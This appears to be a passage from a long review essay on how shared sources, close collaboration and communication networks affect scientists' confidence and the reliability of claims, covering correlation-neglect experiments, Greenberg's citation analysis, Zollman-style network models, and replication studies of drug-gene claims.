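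People don't always make this mistake. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was 0.00 when the reports shared a source and 0.01 when they did not. The published version, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), concludes that most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem wrongly, and that drawing their attention to the correlation had a large effect. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) reports an experiment in which people valued a lottery after watching the results of that lottery and a second one. They showed no correlation neglect of the predicted kind, though their valuations did not follow the rules of probability when the two lotteries were negatively correlated.

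A second set of experiments is more relevant to scientists, who usually read arguments that cite sources. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave people short articles for and against a claim, such as that Japan's economy would keep improving. Some participants read four articles in favor that each cited a different expert, others read four that all cited the same expert, and a comparison group read only one article in favor. Everyone also read one article against the claim, then rated their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100. Each of the five experiments had 240 participants.

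| What participants read | Added confidence from four articles with different sources, compared with one article | Added confidence from four articles with the same source, compared with one article |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| The news articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
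| The news articles, counting only people who had said beforehand that different sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on whether a bear had been seen at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four experiments, articles with one source raised confidence almost as much as those with several, and the difference was not statistically significant in the main analyses. Participants mostly noticed which sources the articles cited, so inattention does not explain the result. There may still be a difference, however. Across the first three experiments combined, different sources raised confidence about 2 points more than a repeated source, with a margin of error of 3.4, so participants may have discounted the repeated source by as much as two-fifths. When Yousif and colleagues left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings in each group of the third experiment, the repeated source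 raised confidence significantly less than different sources, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. But leaving out those ratings made the gap smaller in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, the 6-point gap could be real but too small to detect among the 79 people compared.

The bear experiment is the clearest exception. Almost everyone understands that four newspapers quoting one student are reporting only one sighting. With an economic forecast, people may think the writers chose the most convincing expert, which would make the repetition informative. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out by attributing the essays to students, who couldn't have verified the claims, but they admit even students might have picked the most persuasive source.

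Later work has found more limits. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts in favor of genetically modified crops, which cited either different experts or the same one. Confidence rose about equally over the first few posts, then kept rising for people who saw new experts but leveled off for those who saw the same one. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave a similar result. But both experiments excluded people who badly misremembered the experts, which probably made participants look more discerning than ordinary readers. Connor Desai and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alister and others in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, another study by Connor Desai's team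 reduced the illusion by telling people how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions.

Scientists may do better than these participants because they know their subject and can read the methods. But their task is also harder. Enke and Zimmermann told participants exactly how the reports were connected, whereas scientists have to discover the connections between papers, and some of those connections leave no trace. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* examines papers that cite an older study but not the later one through which their authors learned of it. Readers may think these authors found and judged the older study themselves.

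These experiments make it plausible that researchers overlook shared support, but none varied how close the participants were to the sources, so they don't test whether researchers who work together overlook it more often. Close colleagues might even overlook it less often, because they know who trained whom and which laboratories use the same data.

### Whether a follower's agreement adds anything

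If people give weight to repeated testimony, it matters whether they are wrong to do so. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that agreement from someone who would have followed the source regardless adds nothing. In his example, a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener knows the guru's view, the number of followers is irrelevant. In terms of probability, a follower's agreement multiplies the odds on a claim by

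P(follower agrees | source asserts the claim, claim true) / P(follower agrees | source asserts the claim, claim false)

If a follower would agree with a claim whether it was true or false, the probability of agreement is the same in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence for the claim. Hardwig similarly wrote that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a second person learns that an expert has evidence for it.

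Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that many people who depend on a source, unlike the guru's followers, watch for signs that it is unreliable and would stop believing it if they found any. Their continued belief is therefore some evidence that the source is reliable. David Coady had earlier argued that even a follower who never questions an expert may have been good at choosing which expert to follow.

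The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Goldman's ratio already allows for careful followers. Suppose a colleague who reads a paper endorses it 90% of the time if its claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, while each of the independent positive studies described earlier multiplied them by 4. Endorsements from four such colleagues would multiply the odds by about 5, slightly more than one independent study, as long as the colleagues were likely to overlook different things.

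Close colleagues often fail that condition. Someone trained in the same laboratory as the breathing researchers may be very good at catching mistakes in their statistics but never think to ask where the students sat. Their endorsement is evidence against a statistical mistake, but it doesn't help rule out an effect of the room. Lackey is right that dependent believers can add something, and readers can rationally give their agreement some weight. But readers are mistaken if they treat a colleague's endorsement as protection against errors that the colleague could not have noticed.

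### Insular communities, bubbles and echo chambers

An insular community is a research community whose members get most of their information, and most of the checks on their work, from one another. The four breathing laboratories would be insular if they cited mainly their own papers and journals sent those papers mainly to one of the four for review. Members of an ordinary specialty also share training and read the same journals, but other fields use their results, rivals test those results, and members learn of and consider contrary findings from outside.

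Duede and Evans say that close collaboration can leave scientists in epistemic "bubbles", and elsewhere they write of echo chambers. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes the two in a 2020 article. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear relevant outside voices, often by accident, because they follow their friends or read only what their field publishes. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders. They may hear outside views constantly but dismiss them because of their source.

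Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Members of a bubble may change their minds when shown what they have missed. In an echo chamber, more exposure to outside views can backfire, because members expect outsiders to attack them and take each attack as proof that they were right. Sending the breathing laboratories the paper on the failed test with musicians might be enough if they had never heard of it, but it would probably change nothing if they believed that only people trained by their professor could run the exercise properly.

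Researchers can leave out contrary findings without being hostile to the people who produced them. In a 2019 lecture, *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop describes how she used to cite three twin studies that found a strong genetic influence on children's language disorders. When she came to write a review, she realized that for a year or two she had left out a fourth study with very different results. She knew the study well and had collaborated with its authors. She thinks she had trouble remembering results that did not fit her view.

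### How a claim about beta amyloid gained authority

The neurologist Steven Greenberg traced what can happen when many authors make omissions of this kind. Inclusion body myositis is a disease that damages muscle. According to many papers, patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and this protein injures the fibers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected the 242 papers that discussed whether beta amyloid and related molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle, and the 675 citations connecting those papers on this point.

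Ten of the papers contained the most important original evidence. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim, including three from independent laboratories. These laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibers in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibers. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten.

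The claim then spread mostly through papers that had no new data on it. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through successive citations. Supportive citations increased sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, but supportive paths increased 777-fold, to 220,553. Four review articles by one research group were on 95% of all the paths. Paths multiply faster than the claim spreads, because each new citation of a review adds a path for every chain that already leads out of it. But a reader who followed the citations would very likely have reached the four supportive papers through one of those reviews.

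Some papers misreported the work they cited. One study had found neither beta amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Some papers also stated as fact that beta amyloid builds up before other damage appears, citing papers that had offered this only as a hypothesis.

Greenberg's network fits Nguyen's description of a bubble better than that of an echo chamber. Papers left out the critical evidence, but none attacked it or called its authors incompetent. Two of the six critical papers came from the laboratory that had produced the four supportive ones, so distrust of outsiders can't explain why they received so few citations. Most later authors may never have heard of the critical papers, since no review article mentioned them. The laboratory's own members were not in this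 bubble, because they knew about the critical results they had published and rarely or never cited. A few people's selective citation can therefore create a bubble for everyone who relies on them.

The field was also only partly insular. Independent laboratories had checked the claim and published their results, but those results did not reach most of the people who repeated the claim. In such a field, new independent studies will do little good unless authors and reviewers cite them.

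Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view even if their own information contradicts it. Richardson (2025) argues that common sense can make people alert to cascades, but says the evidence that they are alert is mixed. Joining a cascade can also be sensible for an individual author, because a paper or grant proposal is easier to justify with a claim that colleagues already accept. Greenberg examined nine successful proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, and eight contained selective citation or claims that the cited papers did not support.

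The case supports premise 3 to some extent. More than 200 articles presented the claim as likely or established, and support for it grew much faster than the evidence. But Greenberg measured citations, not confidence, and did not test whether the claim was true. He also chose the example and read the papers himself, although a colleague checked 17% of them, including all those with original data. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* describes inaccurate and distorted citations as common, but a misquotation is a much smaller problem than a literature that leaves out the contrary evidence. It is unclear how many other claims have a similar history.

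### Trust without sameness

The 99 physicists needed trust precisely where they differed, so they are a counterexample to Duede and Evans's view that scientists must become more alike to trust one another. Hardwig notes that all of them were experimentalists who could not have worked out what their results meant for theory, and that most theorists could not have run the experiment. Neither group could have built the equipment. They needed enough common ground to recognize a competent colleague, but that is much less than sharing methods and assumptions.

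Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, goes further and argues that collaboration doesn't require trust at all. He defines trusting colleagues as assuming that they have good reasons for what they say, and relying on them as assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. Reliance allows for frequent failure, as when a baseball manager relies on a batter who will fail more often than not. Machery also quotes a senior scientist whose postdoctoral researcher had been inventing data. She had stopped looking at his original data after his first exciting results. Machery advises her to keep working with others, but to base her reliance on real signs of their competence and intentions.

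Machery accepts that most scientists trust their collaborators, so he does not refute premise 3, which concerns what scientists actually do. But his distinction between trust and reliance weakens the claim that the problem is unavoidable. A scientist who merely relies on a colleague keeps in mind that the colleague may be wrong, a doubt that premise 3 says close researchers lose. These doubts add up, however, when a result depends on many colleagues, as they do in Wimsatt's long chains of reasoning.

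Outsiders can judge experts' competence partly by their track records. Goldman pointed out that someone who knows no astronomy can still check whether a predicted eclipse took place. But this method needs an outcome that people can observe without relying on the experts, and many fields seldom produce one. The record of a researcher who studies breathing would consist of ten positive papers, and the room where the studies were done might explain the results in all of them.

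Documentation can also give researchers a reason to trust work by people they aren't close to. *Micropublications*, which draws on Greenberg's work, proposes linking each claim in a paper to the data and methods behind it, so that readers can see where a chain of citations ends. Such links might have exposed the weakness of the beta amyloid claim fairly early. They would be less useful against errors like the one involving the quiet room, because people document only what they think is worth recording.

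Rivals can provide a stronger check because they have a reason to look for mistakes. Suppose a rival accepts 40% of the true claims she examines and 10% of the false ones. Her agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, as much as an independent study does, while the friendly colleague's endorsement multiplied them by only 1.5. Her rejection is much weaker evidence than her agreement, because she rejects most true claims too. A rival with the same training as the researcher she is checking may still miss the same flaw. Skeptics of group selection did so when they built their models on the same assumptions as its supporters.

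## Network models: whether more communication makes a community less reliable

Contact between researchers can spread errors and encourage misplaced trust. Philosophers have used simple models to argue that it can also do harm even when every study is sound and every researcher is honest. News of a few unlucky results may spread so fast that everyone stops testing a good idea before anyone gets a better result. The models produce this effect, but only under narrower conditions than the early work suggested, and it differs in an important way from the harm that Duede and Evans describe.

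### Two treatments and a network

The best-known model comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who published it in 1998. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), medical researchers know the success rate of an old treatment. A new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse, and they don't know which. Each round of the model has four steps:

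1. Each researcher has a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. Those above 0.5 use the new treatment and the rest use the old one.
2. Each researcher treats a batch of patients and counts the successes.
3. Each researcher sees those results and the results of anyone they have a link to in the network.
4. Each researcher updates by Bayes' rule. They multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by the probability of the results if it is better, divided by their probability if it is worse.

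The only permanent mistake in this model is to abandon the new treatment when it is better. Everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, so using it produces no new information. Once every researcher prefers the old treatment, no more evidence about the new one arrives and the group can never discover a mistake. A group that wrongly prefers the new treatment keeps collecting evidence about it and eventually finds out that it is worse.

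Zollman gives an example with four researchers, A to D. The new treatment is better, but only C and D believe it is, so only they try it. Both get disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one reduces the odds in favor of the new treatment to two-thirds of their previous value. If all four researchers hear both results, even D's belief drops below 0.5 and the group permanently abandons the better treatment. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

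If D had not heard about C's result, she would have carried on with the new treatment. Suppose the four form a ring in the order A, C, B, D, and each hears only from their two neighbors, so C and D do not hear from each other. In one possible continuation, D's next three results are good, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. After seeing these results, B tries the new treatment too, and in the next round B and D both get good results.

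| Belief that the new treatment is better | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Everyone linked, after two disappointing results | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Ring, after the same two results | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Ring, after three good results for D | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Ring, after one more good result each for B and D | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

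All four now use the better treatment. They were lucky, because D had a 40% chance of a second disappointing result, which would have ended the testing. If C and D had been neighbors, the testing would have ended after the first round, as it did when everyone was linked.

### Reliability and speed

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations, with random starting beliefs, of each of three networks: a ring, a "wheel" (a ring in which one member is also linked to everyone else), and a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone. The ring found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often. With ten researchers, batches of 1,000 patients, and treatment success rates of 50% and 50.1%, the ring finds the better treatment about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%.

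The wheel is a small version of a network that Bala and Goyal had studied. They proved that an infinitely long line of researchers who see only their immediate neighbors is certain to find the better option, given mild assumptions about the starting beliefs. If everyone can also see a small "royal family", failure becomes possible, because unlucky results from the family can mislead everyone at once.

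Zollman tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found that the best predictor of failure was density, the share of possible links that exist. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference, which suggests that the royal family's central position is not to blame. Duede and Evans worry about centralized communities, in which a few people write a large share of the papers. In Zollman's model, a network with a dominant center does badly because it has many links, and a network in which everyone has equally many links can do worse.

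Sparse networks are more reliable because unlucky results reach fewer researchers. When only one researcher was still testing the new treatment, a complete six-person network, in which everyone shares results with everyone else, was almost three times as likely to have no testers in the next round as the most reliable six-person network. But good results also spread more slowly in a sparse network. Among six-person networks, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from roughly 200 rounds to well over 1,000. Zollman concludes that the better network depends on whether speed or accuracy matters more.

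### The effect needs a hard problem

Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same at any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks often disappears. They kept the groups of ten and the batches of 1,000 patients but made the new treatment more effective. The middle column below shows why the treatment's effectiveness matters, giving the chance that a batch of 1,000 patients makes the better treatment look worse.

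| True success rate of the new treatment (old: 50%) | Batches that point the wrong way | Advantage of the ring over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | none detected |

At a success rate of 50.1%, a batch of results is almost as likely to favor the worse treatment as the better one. A trial would need about a million patients for a difference that small to be twice its standard error. At 52.5%, most batches favor the better treatment, so a complete network rarely abandons it by chance.

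More researchers also reduce the ring's advantage, because their pooled results are less likely to mislead. With 100 researchers and a 50.1% success rate, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took about a hundred times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds compared with 20. Smaller batches increase the ring's advantage. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network succeed more often than the ring, but they saw no difference between the two in most of the range they explored.

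The mistake also does little harm at Zollman's settings, where a group that abandons the better treatment loses one success per thousand patients. The harm would be greater if the slightly less successful option were a false theory that misled later work, but the model does not include such consequences.

The abstract of a preprint by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published abstract omits that phrase, but the paper still argues against decreasing connectivity. Sparse networks help only when good data are scarce, and it makes little sense to tell researchers to ignore some of their data then. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather researchers keep testing ideas that look unpromising, or require more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Both measures prevent a group from giving up too early and let everyone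 use all the evidence.

That argument is persuasive as advice, but it does not show that the effect is rare in science, because nobody knows which settings of the model resemble a real field. Small effects, few laboratories and small samples are common in some fields where findings often fail to replicate. Rosenstock and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and conclude only that their results should make people somewhat less confident that the effect matters in practice.

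### Keeping rival ideas alive for long enough

Limiting communication helps in these models because it creates transient diversity, a period in which a community pursues several approaches before settling on one. Zollman introduced the term in 2010 and illustrated why such diversity is needed with the history of stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some researchers blamed bacteria and others blamed acid. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, saw no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis for about 20 years. Robin Warren saw bacteria in a patient's stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

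In Zollman's 2010 version of the model, researchers are unsure about both treatments, and their starting beliefs vary in strength. When those beliefs were weak, sparse networks again did best. When they were very strong, the complete network did best, because researchers kept testing both treatments and needed all the available results to change their minds. In sparse networks, researchers with very strong beliefs often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Diversity therefore has to end at some point, and sparse communication and strong starting beliefs, which each preserve it, can do harm in combination.

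Willingness to experiment has a similar effect. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse. A ring does better than a complete network when they do this rarely, and worse when they do it often. Both differences shrink as the problem gets easier. More links help in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner that includes biased researchers who only want to win others over to their view.

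The survey *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) lists further ways to preserve diversity, including having researchers ignore certain groups or giving them a bias toward what they already believe. These habits would look like faults in an individual scientist. They also slow agreement, and some tend to split a community into camps that never agree. Individuals acting in their own interest may also explore too little, because the person who tries an unpromising idea bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

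Zollman concludes that there is no simple answer to whether more connections make beliefs more reliable. In models where people only pool opinions they already hold, for example, a complete network is among the best. In other models the survey describes, researchers exchange arguments as well as results, and whether communication helps depends on how they share information and whether they are willing to pass on arguments against their own position. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion for people who act one after another. The best arrangement may be for everyone to see all earlier choices or for nobody except the last person to see any, depending on the information people have.

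Rosenstock and colleagues note that transient diversity helped in all the models they discuss, whereas cutting links helped only under some settings.

### Experiments with groups of people

Most experiments on this question ask groups to search for a good solution among many. Researchers picture the possible solutions as a landscape in which height represents quality. On a smooth landscape with a single hill, anyone who keeps climbing will reach the top, but on a rugged one with many hills, a group can gather on a low hill and stop looking. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of this work, describes a 2008 experiment by Winter Mason and others in which densely connected groups did best on smooth landscapes and less connected groups did better on rugged ones.

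In a larger study, *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), well-connected networks did better. Earlier research had suggested that networks that spread information slowly would do better on problems that need a lot of exploration. The study consisted of 256 experiments over the web with groups of 16 people. Zollman's survey lists it among those in which limited information helped, but the study's main result was the opposite.

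*Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) provides evidence for partial isolation. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in groups of six combined ingredients to find a cure for an imaginary virus. The most effective cures required two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all six members could constantly see one another's solutions, while other groups were split into three partly isolated pairs. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that nobody in the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, compared with 58% in the partly connected groups.

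The 144 students formed 24 groups, so 58% probably means seven groups out of twelve. If the two arrangements were equally good, a split as lopsided as seven to none would happen by chance only about once in 200 experiments. However, Derex and Boyd designed a problem that rewards separate lines of work, since a group that follows one path together never makes the other discovery it needs. The experiment shows that people converge too early on such a problem, but it can't show how many scientific problems are like this.

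Differences in how people learn from one another may explain some of the conflict between studies. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic found that well-connected networks do better when people adopt the most common solution in their group, and less connected networks do better when people copy the best solution. When people in a dense network copy the best solution, it spreads so quickly that they have little time to look for a better one. People who wait for a solution to become common switch more slowly, which preserves variety even when everyone can see everyone else's solutions.

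The timing of communication matters too. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites work by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which groups that communicated intermittently could outperform groups in constant contact. Hemmatian and colleagues cite evidence that networks that gradually become denser can beat any fixed network, because members first explore alone and then pool their findings. For science, increasing communication gradually is more useful than permanently limiting it, since laboratories could work separately at first and still share everything in the end.

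Hemmatian and colleagues also cite an experiment that is closer to premise 3, the claim that close researchers do not lose confidence when they should. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and others found that when people could see one another's estimates, their opinions converged, and this agreement made them overconfident even though the group's error grew. The participants were volunteers answering questions, though, whereas scientists can also examine the evidence behind a colleague's opinion.

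### Copying theories that look successful

In the search experiments, a player who tries a solution learns how good it is, but scientists usually learn only how well a theory fits the data they have collected. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) builds a model around this difference. Simulated scientists take measurements in an artificial world with patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to those measurements. The scientists exchange data and copy parts of one another's theories. They can also prefer to copy from colleagues whose theories seem most successful, a preference Louis and Dubova call success bias.

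Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations with 20 to 200 scientists each, and varied the settings at random. Unlike real scientists, they could compare a theory's perceived success, which is how well it fits the data the simulated scientists have collected, with its actual success, which is how well it predicts new points from the part of the world it is supposed to explain.

Communities with stronger success bias had somewhat higher perceived success (a correlation of 0.17), but their average actual success was very slightly lower (−0.05). The changes were larger at the extremes, where the worst quarter of theories improved (0.36) and the best quarter got worse (−0.57). Scientists with poor theories gained by copying better ones, but the community stopped exploring alternatives that might have led to an excellent theory. Theories within a community also made much more similar predictions when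 success bias was strong, with a typical distance between two members' predictions of about 5, compared with 21 when the bias was weak.

Louis and Dubova then had a program search for the settings that maximized perceived success. Compared with random settings, the chosen settings ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only at the 32nd for actual success. Louis and Dubova call this an illusion of understanding. It resembles the pattern that Duede and Evans see as a paradox, in which confidence rises as reliability falls.

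Copying is only part of the explanation. The program could also adjust how complex the scientists' theories were, and it selected the maximum in every environment. Complex theories can fit the noise in a scientist's own data, which inflates perceived success even if that scientist never copies anyone. Louis and Dubova found a gap between perceived and actual success without any social learning. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because they describe measuring perceived success by absolute error and actual success by percentage error. The percentile ranks and the separate correlations do not have this problem.

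Louis and Dubova also compare their model with real citations. At the settings that maximized perceived success, influence was about as unequal as citations are in five scientific fields, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.63 to 0.80. This is weak evidence that scientists behave like those in the model, since citations are unequal for many other reasons, as Louis and Dubova acknowledge. Every scientist in a given simulation learned in the same way, so a community that mixes followers with loners might do better.

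*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a model in which people can copy each other or combine their perspectives to find solutions that neither would have reached alone. When people mostly copy, sparse networks do better, and groups often do worse than the same people would have done separately. Dense networks do better when people mostly collaborate. This supports the usual defense of teamwork, but only for teams whose members contribute different ideas. Laboratories whose heads all trained under one professor may have fewer different ideas to combine.

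The kind of information researchers share can matter as much as how many colleagues they share it with. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), simulated researchers choose between the modern theory that burning uses oxygen and the older theory that it releases a substance called phlogiston. Half of them observe how much gas a burning material takes up, and the other half observe how its mass changes. Only the change in mass distinguishes the two theories. If the groups share only what they think each theory predicts, the gas observers keep favoring phlogiston. If they also share how strongly they favor each theory, both groups come to favor oxygen. Deferring to colleagues' conclusions works here because one group has the decisive evidence and interprets it correctly. If that group's scales had been faulty, deferring to its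 conclusions would have spread the error.

### Shared results and shared errors

Zollman's model limits who sees whose results, whereas Duede and Evans are concerned with shared data, methods and people. Each batch of patients in the model is a new sample with no shared error, so the studies are independent in every network, including the complete one. Researchers in the complete network agree because they have all seen the same independent evidence, which is normally a good reason to agree. If they reach the wrong conclusion, it is only because they stopped collecting evidence too soon.

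When laboratories share an error, a sparse network can make the community less reliable instead of more. Suppose slow breathing is slightly worse than an ordinary break before an exam, but every laboratory puts the breathing group in a quiet room, which makes breathing look slightly better. Researchers who keep testing will become certain that breathing works, while those who give up after unlucky early results will be right by accident. Because a sparse network makes giving up less likely, the community would be more likely to settle on the false claim. Fewer links would help only if they also led some laboratories to use different rooms.

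The history of ulcers fits the argument about shared methods better than it fits Zollman's model. Palmer missed the bacteria at least partly because he used a stain that shows them poorly, so other laboratories using the same stain would probably have missed them too. Warren saw them with a different stain. If fewer people had read Palmer's paper, more researchers might have kept looking, but they would also have needed a method that could reveal the bacteria.

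Louis and Dubova's model comes closer to the argument, because its scientists copy parts of theories, faults included. But the greatest harm in the model is to the quality of the best theories, which concerns discovery. Zollman's 2007 model also concerns discovery, since its community can permanently abandon a better treatment but can't permanently accept a worse new one. These models therefore support premise 5, that closeness narrows what a community discovers, at least for hard problems. They offer little support for premise 4, that claims from close communities hold up less often elsewhere. Testing that premise requires records of real claims and the people who published them, such as the data on drugs and genes that Evans and other colleagues analyzed.

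## Overlapping authors and replication: two tests on gene data

The main evidence for premise 4 comes from *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019), which compared thousands of published claims about drugs and genes with the results of automated experiments. *Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020) did something similar for claims about how genes affect one another. In both studies, claims held up less well when the researchers behind them overlapped more. The pattern is probably real in these data, but its size is very uncertain, and neither study can show whether close collaboration causes it.

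### Matching published claims to automated experiments

Each claim in the first study links a drug to an increase or decrease in a gene's expression. For example, one claim is that benzo(a)pyrene, a pollutant found in smoke, decreases the expression of the gene SLC22A3, meaning that cells make less RNA from it. Danchev and colleagues took the claims from a database of findings that curators collect from journals. They compared them with data from LINCS L1000, a US National Institutes of Health program in which robots expose human cells to thousands of drugs and record how gene expression changes. LINCS had tested the same drug and gene for 51,292 of the claims, which came from 3,363 papers.

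LINCS tests each drug on various cell types, doses and exposure times. Danchev and colleagues combined all the results for a drug and a gene into one score. They counted a claim as replicated if the score pointed in the published direction, whatever the size of the effect. LINCS did not follow any paper's protocol, so this is closer to conceptual replication than to direct replication.

By this standard, 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3% when Danchev and colleagues paired claims with LINCS results at random. For 41% of the claims, the LINCS score was clearly different from zero, which they took as a sign that the drug's effect holds across conditions. Of those claims, 60.4% replicated. The other claims replicated 52.2% of the time, hardly better than chance, and Danchev and colleagues left them out of the rest of the analysis.

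They then sorted the remaining claims by how strongly the literature supported them. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2018), an earlier version of the study, lists the number of claims in each group.

| Support in the literature | Claims | Typical number of supporting papers | Replicated more often than chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
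| Very high | 136 | 7 | 45.5% |
| High | 406 | 3 | 34.5% |
| Moderate | 1,908 | 2 | 16.2% |
| Low | 18,688 | 1 | 19.0% |
| More papers against than for | 43 | – | −28.9% |

About 50% of claims would replicate by chance, so the 19.0% in the table means that roughly 60% of claims with low support replicated, compared with 72% in the top two groups combined. Danchev and colleagues see this as a sign that biomedicine corrects itself as papers accumulate. But claims with two supporting papers replicated no more often than claims with one, even though a second independent study should add more evidence than any later one.

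### Measuring overlap between teams

Researchers can assess how independent a claim's supporting papers are only if it has several. Danchev and colleagues therefore excluded claims with low support from their analysis of communities, which left 2,493 of the claims in the table. About three-quarters of the excluded claims had only around two supporting papers.

For each claim, Danchev and colleagues compared every pair of papers using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of authors the two papers share divided by the number of different people who wrote them. If Ana, Ben and Carl wrote one paper and Ana, Ben and Dora wrote another, the papers share two of four authors, so the coefficient is 0.5. The social independence of a claim is 1 minus the average coefficient over all pairs of papers. They calculated methodological independence in the same way from the techniques that papers mention,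 and a third score from the older work that papers cite.

They measured centralization with the Gini coefficient, the same statistic that Koch and colleagues used for datasets. It is 0 if everyone who has published on a claim wrote the same number of papers about it, and higher if a few people wrote many while most wrote only one. The table below shows how the two measures differ for a claim with ten papers by three authors each.

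| Who wrote the ten papers | Social independence | Centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty different people | 1 | 0 |
| One professor on every paper, with two new co-authors each time | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| The same three people every time | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness in the second measure, centralization. Three people who write everything together are the most closed community possible, but they have the same centralization as thirty strangers. Results about centralization therefore apply to communities that a few people dominate, and provide little evidence about closed groups of equals. Such groups may be uncommon in these data, since more centralized communities generally also had lower social independence.

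### What overlap predicts

Pairs of papers with at least one author in common agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time (2,486 of 2,514), compared with 88.9% for pairs with no author in common (18,527 of 20,846). Disagreement was therefore ten times as common between separate teams. Researchers may repeat their own mistakes or hold back results that contradict their earlier papers. They may also keep working with the same cells under the same conditions, where the effect is real.

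Even the 88.9% agreement between separate teams is suspiciously high. If each paper had the right direction 70% of the time and errors were independent, two papers would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). To reach 88.9%, each paper would have to be right about 94% of the time, which is far better than the comparison with LINCS suggests. Either LINCS is often wrong or papers with no common authors also share errors. Selective publication could produce the same agreement if authors and journals prefer results that fit earlier reports.

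Danchev and colleagues next estimated separately how the odds of replication changed with each measure. They rescaled every measure so that 0 was the lowest value in the sample and 1 was the highest. The odds ratio of 6.31 for social independence therefore compares the two ends of the range, and the difference between two ordinary claims would be smaller. The probabilities in the last two columns follow from their 2018 regression results.

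| Measure | Odds ratio, highest value against lowest | 95% confidence interval | Chance of replication at the lowest value | Chance of replication at the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.20 | 9.08 to 59.3 | 32% | 92% |
| Social independence | 6.31 | 4.07 to 9.79 | 26% | 69% |
| Methodological independence | 6.30 | 3.44 to 11.53 | 27% | 70% |
| Independence of cited work | 5.53 | 2.58 to 11.84 | 24% | 64% |
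| Centralization | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 | 69% | 45% |

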